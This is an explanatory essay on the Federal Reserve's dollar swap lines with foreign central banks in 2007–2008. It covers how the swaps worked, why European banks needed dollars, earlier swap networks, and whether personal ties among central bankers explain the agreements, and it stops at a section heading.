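# Central bank swap lines and personal ties among central bankers in the 2008 crisis

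## How a dollar swap line works and why European banks needed one

A central bank swap line is an agreement in which one central bank lends its currency to another in return for the borrower's currency, and the two later reverse the swap at the same exchange rate. During the financial crisis that began in August 2007, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) used these lines to supply dollars to other countries. It opened the first two in December 2007, for the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008 it had agreed lines with fourteen foreign central banks and refused at least seven others. The amount lent through the lines peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008, over a quarter of the Fed's total assets (Fleming and Klagge 2010, *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*).

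A small number of officials negotiated these agreements, sometimes within days. There is disagreement about how far their acquaintance and trust in one another explain the speed and the choice of partners. The answer bears on what governments and AI companies could do if an AI system, or someone misusing one, harmed several countries at once and they had only days to act together. But a quick agreement may instead have a financial explanation. The need may be large and the risk small, and the lender may gain something too, whether or not the officials know each other.

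### Long-term assets, short-term dollars

In the years before the crisis, European banks bought American assets on a very large scale. They lent dollars to companies and hedge funds and bought securities made from bundles of US mortgages. Worldwide, banks' foreign claims grew from $10 trillion at the start of 2000 to $34 trillion by the end of 2007, and the growth was most striking in Europe. By mid-2007, the foreign claims of Swiss banks were more than seven times Switzerland's annual output.

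A German bank can pay for a dollar security in three ways. It can borrow euros and sell them for dollars, but then it loses money if the dollar falls. It can borrow dollars from another bank or from a money market fund, which invests savers' cash in short-term debt. Or it can borrow euros and turn them into dollars through a foreign exchange swap, a private contract to trade two currencies today and trade them back on a set date at a set rate. The last two methods, both forms of dollar funding, protect the bank from exchange-rate losses but leave it owing dollars, usually soon. In 2007, contracts of less than seven days made up 78 percent of turnover in foreign exchange swaps. A bank with a long-term mortgage security might therefore have to renew its dollar funding every week. American banks had a steadier source of dollars in the deposits of American households and firms, which most European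 banks lacked.

Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that central banks own, estimated how much European banks had to keep renewing. Let A be a bank's dollar assets, A_L the part of them that is long-term, and L_L the bank's long-term dollar debts. Whatever the bank did not borrow long-term it borrowed short-term, through loans or swaps, so it has A − L_L to renew. It can cover A − A_L of this from assets that mature soon or sell easily. What remains is the dollar funding gap:

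(A − L_L) − (A − A_L) = A_L − L_L

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of dollar assets, $70 billion of them long-term, and $30 billion of long-term dollar debt. It has $70 billion of short-term borrowing to renew and $30 billion of liquid assets to cover it, which leaves a gap of $40 billion.

The BIS had no direct data on maturities, so McGuire and von Peter (2009) used the type of customer as a stand-in. They treated banks' dealings with each other as short-term and their dealings with everyone else as long-term. *The US dollar shortage in global banking* estimated the major European banks' dollar funding gap at $1.1–1.3 trillion in mid-2007. Their longer, revised version from October 2009, *The US dollar shortage in global banking and the international policy response*, lowered the estimate to $1.0–1.2 trillion. Dutch, German, Swiss and British banks had the largest gaps.

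Both figures are lower bounds. Money market funds, from which savers can withdraw quickly, had lent European banks roughly another $1 trillion. The gap comes to $2.0–2.2 trillion if that money counts as short-term, and to $6.5 trillion if all borrowing from non-banks does. The economists were less sure where the dollars came from. In the revised version, European banks covered the gap with $432 billion from other banks, $386 billion that central banks had deposited with them, and $315 billion through foreign exchange swaps, down from an estimate of $800 billion for swaps seven months earlier.

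### What changed on 9 August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its investment funds, saying it could no longer value them because trading in the assets they held had dried up. Other banks began to ask which of their borrowers had similar assets. Fleming and Klagge write that lending between banks for longer than one night shrank to little or nothing.

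The usual measure of the strain is the gap between two interest rates, Libor and the overnight index swap rate. Libor is the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from each other without collateral for a period such as three months. The overnight index swap rate reflects the average overnight rate that traders expect over the same period. The gap is the extra interest a lender demands for tying up money for three months instead of lending it afresh each day. It was very narrow before August 2007, then jumped and stayed high until September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the gap widened much further.

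Banks also needed more dollars than their books showed. Many had promised emergency finance to structured investment vehicles, companies that held mortgage securities and funded them by selling short-term debt known as asset-backed commercial paper. When investors stopped buying the paper, the banks had to provide the money. *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C* (Wiggins and Metrick, 2015) reports that the amount of this paper outstanding in the United States fell by almost $200 billion in August alone. Selling assets offered the banks little relief because selling in such a market meant large, immediate losses. European banks' dollar claims in fact rose by about 3 percent between mid-2007 and the autumn of 2008.

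By December the trouble had reached the private swap market too. William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, told the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets monetary policy and authorizes swap lines, that trades had become smaller and some dealers had stopped quoting prices. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007), also records him imagining a lender who asks "Do I want to lend at term?" and then "Do I want to lend at term to you?" He thought it very hard to tell the two worries apart.

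The extra cost of getting dollars by way of euros can be calculated. Suppose a bank needs one dollar, and S is today's price of a euro in dollars. It borrows 1/S euros at the euro interest rate r€ and swaps them for the dollar. At the end it owes (1 + r€)/S euros, and it has already fixed the price F at which it will buy them back. The detour has cost it F(1 + r€)/S dollars, where a direct loan would have cost 1 + r$. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu (2010), in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs*, track the difference, which traders call the basis:

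basis = (F/S)(1 + r€) − (1 + r$)

Suppose the spot rate S is 1.45 dollars per euro, the one-year forward rate F is 1.46, and one-year interest rates are 4.5 percent in euros and 5 percent in dollars. Borrowing euros and swapping them into dollars then costs about 5.22 percent, so the basis, the extra cost over borrowing dollars directly, is 0.22 percentage points. In calm markets the basis stays near zero because traders borrow dollars directly and lend them through swaps until the profit disappears. From August 2007 traders could not borrow enough dollars to close the gap, and the basis rose, passing four percentage points in October 2008.

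### Why the European central banks could not supply the dollars themselves

When banks run short of euros, the ECB can lend them any amount, because it creates euros by adding to the balances that commercial banks hold with it. Only the Fed can create dollars this way, so other central banks can lend only the dollars they already own, buy or borrow.

Most central banks hold some dollars in their foreign exchange reserves. In mid-2007 the reserves of the euro area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom totaled $294 billion, about a quarter of the lowest BIS estimate of European banks' dollar funding gap.

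That comparison overstates how inadequate reserves were when the Fed made its first decision. On the December 2007 call, William Poole, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked what a swap would give the ECB that it did not already have. Nathan Sheets, a Fed economist, agreed that the euro area's central banks had roughly $200 billion in reserves, ten times the limit of the proposed line. He argued instead that if the ECB worked with the Fed, the Fed would learn earlier what the ECB meant to do with its dollars and would find it easier to control US interest rates. Poole voted against the ECB's line and, five days later, against the Swiss one. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2007) give the size of the reserves as his reason both times. A lack of reserves therefore does not explain the first lines, but it helps explain the later, larger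 ones, since by December 2008 the ECB alone owed the Fed $291 billion.

A central bank could also sell its own currency for dollars in the market, but it would then be bidding against the commercial banks it was trying to help.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member governments in financial difficulty, was a poor fit for other reasons. It lends from a limited pool of money and cannot create dollars, so banks could not count on it to meet whatever demand arose. McGuire and von Peter add that an international lender lacks a supervisor's information about the commercial banks that would end up with its money, and may find it hard to keep them from taking more risk once help is available. A swap line leaves the judgement of each bank to the central bank of its own country or currency area, which is closer to the work of supervision. IMF loans also usually come with conditions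 on a government's economic policy, such as budget reform. These would not have helped the euro area's private banks, which in 2007 needed dollars for a few weeks at a time.

European banks with offices in the United States could also borrow dollars there, including from the Fed, and send them home. They used this route heavily, and between mid-2007 and the autumn of 2008 the debts of these offices to lenders in the United States grew by $329 billion. But a bank without an American office, or with its best collateral in Europe, could not borrow as much as it needed this way.

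### A drawing of $10 billion, step by step

A drawing is an actual use of a swap line, not the limit on how much a central bank may use. The example here is based on the ECB's first operation of December 2007 and uses a round exchange rate of $1.45 per euro. The ECB's *Measures designed to address elevated pressures in short-term funding markets* (2007) set the operation's term at 28 days from 20 December.

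On that day the Fed adds $10 billion to the ECB's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In return, the ECB adds €6.897 billion, at $1.45 per euro, to the Fed's account at the ECB. Each central bank pays in a currency it can create. At the same time, they agree to reverse the trade on 17 January at the same exchange rate.

| Date | The ECB pays the Fed | The Fed pays the ECB |
|---|---|---|
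| 20 December 2007 | €6.897 billion | $10 billion |
| 17 January 2008 | $10 billion plus about $36 million interest | €6.897 billion |

The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area, taking collateral under its own rules, and has the money sent to whichever bank handles each borrower's dollar payments. When the Fed announced the first swap lines, it also announced the Term Auction Facility (TAF), which auctioned loans of about 28 days to banks in the United States. The ECB charged its own borrowers the rate set in the TAF auction. MarketPulse (2007), a currency news site, gives 4.65 percent for the auction of 17 December. Dollar money markets count 360 days to the year, so the interest on $10 billion for 28 days is $10 billion × 0.0465 × 28/360, or about $36 million. The ECB collects this from the commercial banks and passes it all to the Fed.

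The Fed pays no interest on the euros, and it agrees to leave them where they are, because investing them would add money to the euro market and disturb the ECB's control over that market. Similarly, an extra $10 billion in the US banking system would tend to push overnight interest rates below the Fed's target, so the Fed has to take the same amount out elsewhere. At first it did this by reducing its holdings of US Treasury securities.

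### Who bears which risk

Neither central bank gains or loses if the exchange rate moves during the 28 days. If the euro falls to $1.30, the Fed's €6.897 billion would fetch only $8.97 billion in the market, but the ECB still owes the full $10 billion. If the euro rises to $1.60, the euros are worth $11.03 billion, but the Fed must still return them for $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's 2009 explanatory page *Central bank liquidity swaps* states that the dollar value of a swap in the Fed's accounts does not change with market exchange rates.

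If a commercial bank fails after borrowing $500 million of the ECB's dollars, the ECB can sell the bank's collateral but must cover any shortfall itself, because it owes the Fed the full $10 billion whether or not its own borrowers repay. The Fed has no contract with the failed bank. Fed officials were content with this division of labour. The transcript of the FOMC's 11 December meeting includes the comment "That is their problem" about the possibility that the ECB might have to ration the dollars among its banks (Federal Reserve, 2007).

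The Fed's risk is that the foreign central bank does not repay the dollars, leaving the Fed with only the foreign currency. With the euro at $1.30, selling the €6.897 billion would leave the Fed about $1 billion short. It might have trouble selling the euros at all, since they sit in an account at the central bank that has just defaulted. An ECB default was a remote prospect, and Sheets told the FOMC that the line carried "virtually no credit risk". The risk is greater with a small country. A central bank that cannot find dollars to repay the Fed is likely to be one whose currency has already collapsed, so the collateral would lose its value just when the Fed needed it. If the Fed refused a small country a line for this reason, personal ties are not needed to explain the refusal.

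### What the Federal Reserve gained

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told the FOMC in December 2007 that Europe was short of dollars early in the day, and that this often made the federal funds rate open high. This is the overnight rate at which American banks lend to each other, and the Fed steers it to carry out monetary policy. European banks were bidding for dollars in New York's morning, before their own markets closed. Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea with hourly data from August 2002 to October 2009. Until July 2007, the average rate was about the same before and after 1 p.m. From August 2007 the morning rate was commonly higher, and the difference was greatest in the weeks after Lehman failed. The data support Bernanke's account but don't show how much of the difference was due to European demand. Some of it may have arisen because American banks had also begun to hold on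 to cash in the morning and lend it out once they knew what they needed.

The Fed's lending to the ECB was also meant to protect American markets, including the lenders and investors in them. A European bank that could not renew its dollar borrowing would have to default on its existing lenders, including money market funds, or sell its American securities at whatever price it could get. Such forced sales lower the value of the same securities at every other bank that holds them. Bernanke named these fire sales as perhaps the most important danger if borrowing costs stayed high. He also pointed to Libor, because the interest rates on many other contracts are tied to it.

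Several members of the committee doubted that lending would help much. Gary Stern, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, thought the banks' real trouble was losses and too little capital. Bernanke agreed that credit losses and doubtful valuations were the main problem, but he believed that the shortage of cash was making it worse. In hindsight, McGuire and von Peter raise the related objection that banks may have put off repairing their balance sheets because they could borrow dollars from central banks.

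### Who could approve a line

The Fed already had the legal authority to set up swap lines, so Congress did not have to vote. Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed deal in foreign currencies under the direction of the FOMC, and a swap is formally a purchase of euros with an agreement to sell them back. At full strength, the committee has twelve votes. Seven belong to the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington, one belongs to the president of the New York Fed, and four rotate among the presidents of the other eleven regional Reserve Banks. In December 2007 the Board of Governors approved the TAF and the FOMC approved the swap lines (Federal Reserve, 2007). The New York Fed then carried out the trades.

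The Fed had used swap lines before the crisis. From the 1960s to 1998 it kept standing lines, which have no expiry date and need no new negotiation before each use, so that central banks could intervene in currency markets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it opened temporary lines of $50 billion for the ECB, $30 billion for the Bank of England and $10 billion for the Bank of Canada, which all expired after thirty days. The lines it opened in December 2007 were also temporary, lasting up to 180 days unless the FOMC extended them.

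On the European side, the decision was up to the ECB's Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's executive board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks. The FOMC approved the ECB's line on a single conference call, and in September 2008 it delegated decisions on swap lines to the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, an even smaller group of senior Fed officials.

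## How central bankers knew one another before 2007

Because so few officials had to agree before the Fed could open a swap line, it may have mattered whether they already knew their counterparts abroad. In *This Time It's Personal*, the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe (2022) argues that it did, because central banks lend to each other directly and at short notice only when their leaders share trust and goodwill. Trust here means expecting another person to do what is right even though no outside party can force them to. Goodwill means friendship and a sense of obligation, which let one governor ask another for a favour. Leaders who lack both have to act alone or turn to a lender such as the IMF. Her evidence includes interviews with Bernanke and four other governors who held office during the crisis, and with fifteen deputies, FOMC officials and staff.

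Trust between central bankers is hard to observe separately from the swap lines it is supposed to explain. Sahasrabuddhe calls a swap agreement "a meaningful signal of trust", but it is circular to infer trust from an agreement and then use that trust to explain the agreement. Contact is easier to establish, for example by checking whether two people worked in the same place in the same year. If they met before the crisis, their contact also can't have been a result of it.

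### The Basel meetings

The BIS has hosted central bankers in Basel since 1930. The governors of its member central banks, now 63, meet every two months, as the BIS explains in *The Basel Process*. All of them belong to the All Governors' Meeting, which discusses topics of general interest. The smaller Global Economy Meeting brings together 30 governors, whose economies produce about four fifths of the world's output, to discuss the economic outlook and risks to the financial system. Another 22 governors attend as observers. The meeting also guides the work of three committees of central bank officials. The Fed's chairman and the president of the New York Fed each have a seat.

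The circle was narrower in 2007 than under these 2026 arrangements. The BIS was largely European until the mid-1990s, according to Swissinfo's *How a secretive central bankers’ club responds to crises*. In *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity*, the historian Catherine Schenk (2020) describes long resistance among past governors to widening the BIS's membership and dates its broader governance from 2010.

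Even so, full membership of the Global Economy Meeting is a poor guide to which central banks received swap lines. During the crisis, the Fed refused lines to India, Indonesia and Turkey, which are full members on today's lists, but granted them to Denmark, Norway and New Zealand, which are only observers.

Governors also meet over dinner, by invitation only. In *Bankers' Trust*, a book that develops the same argument, Sahasrabuddhe reports that several central bankers thought the dinner especially important because it was small and confidential. They said regular guests formed stronger ties with each other than with the governors who usually did not attend. The BIS publishes no record of what anyone says at these gatherings. Stefan Gerlach, a former BIS economist, told Swissinfo that governors can complain freely about their finance ministers because nothing will leak. The journalist Adam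 LeBor calls the institution "opaque, elitist and anti-democratic". The secrecy also makes it hard to test whether the dinners had any effect, since the main witnesses are people who attended them.

The officials who run a central bank's dealings in the money and currency markets usually carry out its swaps, rather than the governor. These officials have their own meetings in Basel. The Markets Committee follows financial markets and what they mean for central banks' operations, while the Committee on the Global Financial System looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole. The Markets Committee grew out of a group of foreign exchange managers who began meeting in the early 1960s, when their central banks were jointly holding down the market price of gold. The group discussed swap lines from early on. Schenk found that Canada and Japan joined its regular meetings in October 1964 because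 they already had swap lines with the Fed and the other members discussed the lines there.

Regular contact could speed up an agreement even between people who don't much like each other. Cooper (2006), in *Almost a century of central bank cooperation*, distinguishes several degrees of cooperation, from exchanging statistics to acting jointly. Between these extremes, officials compare their views of how the economy works. An official who has heard a counterpart explain such views for years has a fair idea of how that person will react in an emergency, and can propose something they are likely to accept.

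### The swap network of the 1960s

Charles Coombs, who ran the New York Fed's foreign department, built the first large network of Fed swap lines to protect American gold. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a foreign central bank could exchange its dollars for gold at the US Treasury at $35 an ounce. By late 1960 foreigners held more dollars than the Treasury's gold could cover. The Fed wanted to give foreign central banks a reason to keep their dollars.

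Suppose the Swiss National Bank held $100 million more than it wanted. The Fed gave the Swiss another $100 million in exchange for francs, and both agreed to reverse the trade after three months at the same exchange rate. The Fed then used the francs to buy $100 million from the Swiss. The Swiss had as many dollars as before, but the Fed had promised to take back $100 million of them at a fixed price. The Swiss would lose nothing on that amount if the dollar fell, so they had less need to ask for gold.

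In *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962*, Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz (2014) traced the network through the Fed's files. The Fed opened its first line, with the Bank of France, in March 1962. By the end of that year it had lines with the central banks of nine countries, totaling $900 million, and by August 1971 it had $11.7 billion of lines with fourteen central banks and the BIS. Foreign central banks could also draw on the lines, and they drew $15.3 billion over the period. Britain accounted for more than half.

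Coombs did much of this in person. The Fed had traditionally stayed away from the Basel meetings until he and his president, Alfred Hayes, began to attend in 1960. The third chapter of *Bankers' Trust*, which draws on his memoir and on central bank archives, describes his visits to colleagues' homes. He drank beer by the fireplace of Johannes Tüngeler of the German Bundesbank, and wrote that he had never trusted another central banker more. In January 1962 he discussed his gold problem with Julien-Pierre Koszul, who managed the Bank of France's foreign business, at Koszul's Paris apartment. Koszul suggested that each bank credit the other's account and reverse the entries three months later, when "the money on both sides disappears, and everything is unchanged". They agreed on $50 million, although Koszul's governor disliked the scheme.

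Coombs had no such friend at the Bank of England. Roy Bridge, who managed its currency operations, wrote that he "had not yet come to trust" him. Coombs wanted a line of up to $300 million, and Bridge bargained it down to $50 million. Lord Cromer, the Bank's governor, won his staff over by telling them that Tüngeler and Max Iklé of the Swiss National Bank had privately told him the New York Fed always warned them before it acted in the market. This is good evidence that personal ties mattered, because Britain was the New York Fed's closest financial partner and economic ties alone would predict that it came first.

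But Bridge also objected to the plan itself, because he thought the swap would artificially swell Britain's reserves and the Fed might use sterling to prop up the dollar. Schenk, who also worked from the archives, concludes that the Fed pushed the system on Europeans who could not see the point of permanent lines. One senior Bank of England official advised that the offer deserved a refusal on business grounds, though it had symbolic value. The chapter *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network* likewise describes the Bank as joining to do the Fed a favour. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from doubts about Coombs and how much from doubts about swaps. When the pound came under heavy selling in 1963, Cromer proposed raising the limit tenfold to $500 million, and Coombs gladly agreed. By then Britain needed the money, which may have mattered as much as any new warmth between the two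 banks.

The Fed was selective about its swap partners even then. It turned down Venezuela for not meeting the IMF's rules on currency convertibility, and Ireland for having too small an economy. Schenk adds that the Fed feared other small states would ask next if it accepted Ireland. In 1967 the FOMC tried and failed to write down general criteria for its existing partners.

One of these lines worked much like the ones the Fed would set up in 2007. From 1966 to 1968 the BIS drew dollars from the Fed five times and deposited them with commercial banks outside the United States. It first did this in December 1966, drawing $200 million because those banks tended to run short of dollars at year-end. The Fed worried that high dollar interest rates abroad would push up U.S. rates, much as Bernanke would four decades later.

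### Why the Fed closed the network

In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign central banks' dollars for gold, and the swap network lost its original purpose. The Fed had drawn foreign currencies that it now had to buy back at higher prices. The Fed and the Treasury needed seven and a half years to pay off these debts, and the Fed alone lost $989 million. For the rest of the decade the Fed used the swap lines to borrow currencies, mostly German marks, to support the dollar. The Bundesbank began to ask for conditions, so the Fed built up its own reserves and from 1980 no longer borrowed for this purpose. Sweden's drawing of February 1981 was the last by any foreign central bank in the Group of Ten, the main club of rich countries.

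The rescue of Mexico in 1994 and 1995 made several FOMC members even warier of swap lines. Congress had refused to guarantee loans to Mexico, and the members feared that lending through swap lines would look like a way around its decision. On 17 November 1998 the committee closed all its standing lines except those with Canada and Mexico, which belonged to a regional agreement. The closed lines had gone unused for years, and the euro would have required new contracts anyway.

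Three senior Fed officials, Fisher, Kohn and Truman, had already thought of another use for the swap lines. In a 1996 memo, they recommended keeping some way to supply dollars to foreign central banks whose commercial banks suddenly lost their dollar funding. Bordo and colleagues credit them with "uncanny prescience". Donald Kohn was still at the Fed in December 2007, by then as vice chairman.

### Three lines in three days

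The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the offices and communications through which New York's banks paid each other. Some banks had spare cash and could not find borrowers, while others waited for payments that did not arrive. Many American branches of foreign banks also could not borrow from the Fed, because they had not placed enough collateral with it.

The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, and the president of the New York Fed were both abroad. Roger Ferguson, the vice chairman, was the only governor in Washington and led the first response, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Roger Ferguson*. According to Yale New Bagehot's case study *United States*, the FOMC met on 12, 13 and 14 September and approved a swap line each day, first for the ECB, then for Canada and then for Britain. Canada already had a standing line of $2 billion, which the FOMC enlarged. Mervyn King, then a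 deputy governor of the Bank of England, agreed the British line with Ferguson. The Bank said in its notice, *Dollar Swap Facility* (2001), that the dollars would help banks in Britain to settle payments.

The BIS was trying to borrow dollars from American commercial banks and lend them to European central banks. The Fed considered depositing dollars with the BIS for it to lend on, but Ferguson recalled that this seemed too complicated. A swap was simpler, and the Fed already knew how to do one.

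Only the ECB used its line. It drew $5.4 billion on 12 September 2001, owed $19.5 billion at the peak and had repaid everything by 17 September. The New York Fed's *Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2001) is dated 13 September, a day after the first drawing, so the two central banks seem to have moved billions before the paperwork was complete. This may reflect trust between the people involved, though the FOMC had already voted and the ECB was very unlikely to default.

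### What outlasted the people

Personal ties between central banks often end when someone leaves. In the 1920s Benjamin Strong of the New York Fed and Montagu Norman of the Bank of England were close friends and supported each other's policies. Sahasrabuddhe cites the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who thinks that Strong's death in 1928 hurt cooperation in the Depression because his successor had no such friendships. The Fed also lost people with personal ties abroad between 2001 and 2007. Greenspan retired, and Ferguson, with whom King had agreed the 2001 swap line, resigned on 28 April 2006, according to Federal Reserve History's *Roger W. Ferguson, Jr*.

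A few officials from 2001 were still at the Federal Reserve in 2007. Its minutes for October 2001 list Kohn as the FOMC's secretary and economist and William Poole as a voting member. Poole therefore knew about the 2001 swap lines at first hand, but he still voted against both lines in December 2007.

The contracts, procedures and accounts lasted better than personal ties, and lawyers and operations staff could reuse them whether or not the governors were friends. The Fed's 2001 agreement with the ECB already contained most of the terms of the December 2007 drawing, including the single exchange rate and the interest-free euro account. It also required the FOMC, or someone acting for it, to approve each drawing. The main financial change in 2007 was to tie the interest rate to the TAF auctions. The FOMC had standing rules for approving drawings, including a role for its Foreign Currency Subcommittee,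 and the New York Fed had accounts at the other central banks.

Even so, this knowledge could have been lost. Nathan Sheets took over the Fed's international finance division in September 2007. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's 2019 *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*, he recalled finding a message his predecessor had left in a drawer, suggesting that the Fed might phase out its last two swap lines, with Canada and Mexico, once the present trouble was over. Three months later he was advising the FOMC to open new ones. The abstract of *Central bank co-operation and international liquidity in the financial crisis of 2008-9* describes a "revival" of practical cooperation, which fits with swap lines having nearly gone out of use.

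### Who knew whom

| Officials | Earlier contact | Their positions in December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Bernanke and Mervyn King | Shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s | Fed chairman since February 2006; governor of the Bank of England since 2003 |
| King and Jean-Claude Trichet | Met at Cambridge University decades before the crisis | Trichet had been president of the ECB since 2003 |
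| Bernanke and Trichet | First met in New York during an IMF meeting | As above |
| Donald Kohn and Paul Tucker | Knew each other through the Basel meetings | Fed vice chairman since 2006; head of markets at the Bank of England since 2002 |
| King and Roger Ferguson | Agreed the 2001 line | Ferguson had left the Fed |
| Masaaki Shirakawa | Represented the Bank of Japan in New York earlier in his career | Professor in Kyoto; became governor in April 2008 |

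Bernanke and King were both academic economists when they met, and they had a reunion lunch soon after Bernanke became chairman. King met Trichet, a career civil servant, when Trichet came to Cambridge to study the British tax system. Despite these friendships, King disagreed with both men about the crisis. Bernanke and Trichet saw a danger to the banks and the whole economy and wanted to act fast. King saw it as a correction after years of excess in banking and thought their first response was an overreaction.

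Shirakawa's posting is weaker evidence of personal ties than the others. As the Bank of Japan's general manager for the Americas, he worked in New York and would have had good reason to know people at the New York Fed, but we can't tell from the posting whom he trusted there or whether they were still in office when he became governor.

Kohn and Tucker are the clearest example of a working relationship below the heads of the central banks, and they talked again in late 2007 as the first swap lines were being arranged. Kohn had worked at the Fed since the 1970s and Tucker at the Bank of England since 1980. Kohn told Sahasrabuddhe that central bankers no longer write each other long letters as they did in Strong's day, but that regular contact still gives them a sense of one another's personalities.

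### Governors or their deputies?

Bernanke had been chairman for 22 months when the Fed opened its first lines. The Basel meetings took place every two months, so he could have attended about eleven by then. He had already served as a Fed governor from 2002 to 2005, and he told Sahasrabuddhe that an early priority as chairman was to build cordial working relationships with policymakers abroad. But apart from his link with King, there is little sign of the decades-long acquaintance that some accounts of central banking describe.

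The European leaders had worked in central banking for much longer. King had been at the Bank of England since 1991, and Trichet had run the Bank of France for ten years before he moved to the ECB. On the American side, the people with long experience were mainly Kohn and career staff such as Sheets, who had joined the Fed in 1993. Sheets recalled that his division had many contacts in foreign central banks and finance ministries and spent much of the crisis explaining to them what the Fed was doing.

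William Dudley is the exception among the people who did the practical work. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* of 2020, he said that he and the head of international finance at the Board were deeply involved in arranging the dollar swap auctions. But Dudley had joined the New York Fed only in January 2007, after twenty years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and his posts on the BIS board and its committees began in 2009. He knew the markets well but had hardly had time to form friendships in Basel. Evidently a newcomer could arrange a swap if he had an existing contract and experienced colleagues to rely on.

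One former Fed official nonetheless told Sahasrabuddhe in an interview that leaders held the earliest conversations privately, often without their own staff knowing, and later brought in senior colleagues to carry out what they had agreed. The official raised personal relationships before she had asked a question. But people who agree to such an interview usually know its subject, and her interviewees were recalling events from about a decade or more earlier. If the account is right, the lines began in conversations between governors, some of whom had known each other for only a short time, and the long acquaintance among deputies and staff helped more to carry out the lines than to start them. Bernanke's oldest tie was with King, but the first two lines went to the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, and the Bank of England did not have one until September 2008.

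## The European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank, August to December 2007

The Fed's first swap line of the crisis took about four months to arrange. Bernanke mentioned the idea the day after BNP Paribas froze its funds, and the Fed could work from its 2001 contract with the ECB. But the ECB did not want a swap on its own. When Bernanke and Trichet found a form that suited both central banks, the Fed put the plan aside because markets were improving.

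### August: plenty of euros, few dollars

On 9 August the ECB offered euro-area banks as much money as they wanted at 4 percent, and they borrowed €94.8 billion. The next day it lent them another €61 billion. These loans were in euros, but many of the banks needed dollars and bid for them in New York. On the morning of 10 August, foreign banks there were paying about 6 percent for overnight money, while American banks were paying 5.75 percent and the Fed's target was 5.25 percent.

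The FOMC held a conference call that morning. Bernanke asked for no decision, but he ended the call by listing some steps the Fed might take if the trouble continued, starting with a swap line to get more dollars to Europe. The transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, also shows how little the Fed knew about European banks. Dennis Lockhart, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asked whether any European or Japanese institutions were in serious trouble. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, had no direct information. He said foreign supervisors had not told the Fed of a major European bank in difficulty, but that didn't mean there wasn't one. Years of meetings in Basel had not given the Fed knowledge of these banks' condition, though the banks' own supervisors may not have understood it clearly either.

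A week later, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) warned that the risks to economic growth had risen appreciably. The Fed also tried to attract more borrowers to its discount window, which lends against collateral to American banks and the American branches of foreign ones. By September it had cut the interest rate there from one percentage point above its target rate to half a point above. Many banks still stayed away because others might take such borrowing as a sign of distress, a problem central bankers call stigma.

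Both the Fed and the ECB were somewhat reluctant to use swaps that summer. *Bankers' Trust* cites the journalist David Wessel, who wrote that key people at the two banks held back from the obvious step for different reasons. European central bankers later said they had not expected difficulty getting dollars from the Fed, which the historian Adam Tooze offers as a possible reason for the ECB's lack of hurry. Bernanke told the FOMC in December that the Fed had thought for some time that a swap would help, but that the ECB had refused one except as part of a broader operation.

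### The plan of 18 September

By mid-September, Bernanke and Trichet had come up with a broader operation in their conversations. The idea was to hold auctions in the United States and Europe at the same time, with the Fed supplying the ECB's dollars through a swap. Fed staff were designing the loan auctions, an early version of the TAF, as a way around the stigma of the discount window. Banks would receive the money a few days after bidding, so taking part would not make them look desperate. The Swiss National Bank wanted to join.

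Under the plan described in the transcript of the 18 September FOMC meeting, the Federal Reserve would auction up to $20 billion of 28-day loans each week. Banks would repay the first week's loans just as the fifth week's went out, so the total would level off at $80 billion after four weeks. The ECB would auction up to $10 billion a week in the same way, and the Swiss National Bank up to $5 billion, for totals of $40 billion and $20 billion.

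Eric Rosengren, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, asked why European banks should be able to borrow in both the United States and Europe. He would have preferred them to borrow at home, where the central bank knew more about their condition. Karen Johnson, Sheets's predecessor as head of international finance, answered that the American branches of foreign banks held US licenses, and that shutting them out of the auctions would overturn the Fed's policy of treating them like American banks. Dudley added that a bank might have some of its collateral in each place.

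Geithner thought this was a good reason to have the swap. Without one, European banks short of dollars could turn only to the Fed, which could not easily tell whether they were short of cash or insolvent. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve’s Swap Lines*, describe another option officials debated early in the crisis, which was for the Fed to lend directly to foreign banks against collateral held by their central banks. The Fed would have had to assess banks and securities it barely knew and bear the losses if it misjudged them. It therefore wanted the ECB to take on this work, regardless of what Bernanke thought of Trichet.

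Most of the committee's doubts were about the American auctions. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, thought they would subsidize the riskiest banks and teach markets to expect help whenever lending between banks became expensive. He was more comfortable with the swap, because the European central banks would bear the credit risk. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed did not oppose a swap, though he warned that the public might think the Fed was bailing out Europeans. Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed said she would approve lines for both central banks whether or not the auctions went ahead.

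The FOMC found the swap easier to accept than the auctions, but the ECB would not take a swap unless it was part of a wider operation. The swap line therefore had to wait until the Fed was ready to hold auctions.

### Eleven weeks of waiting

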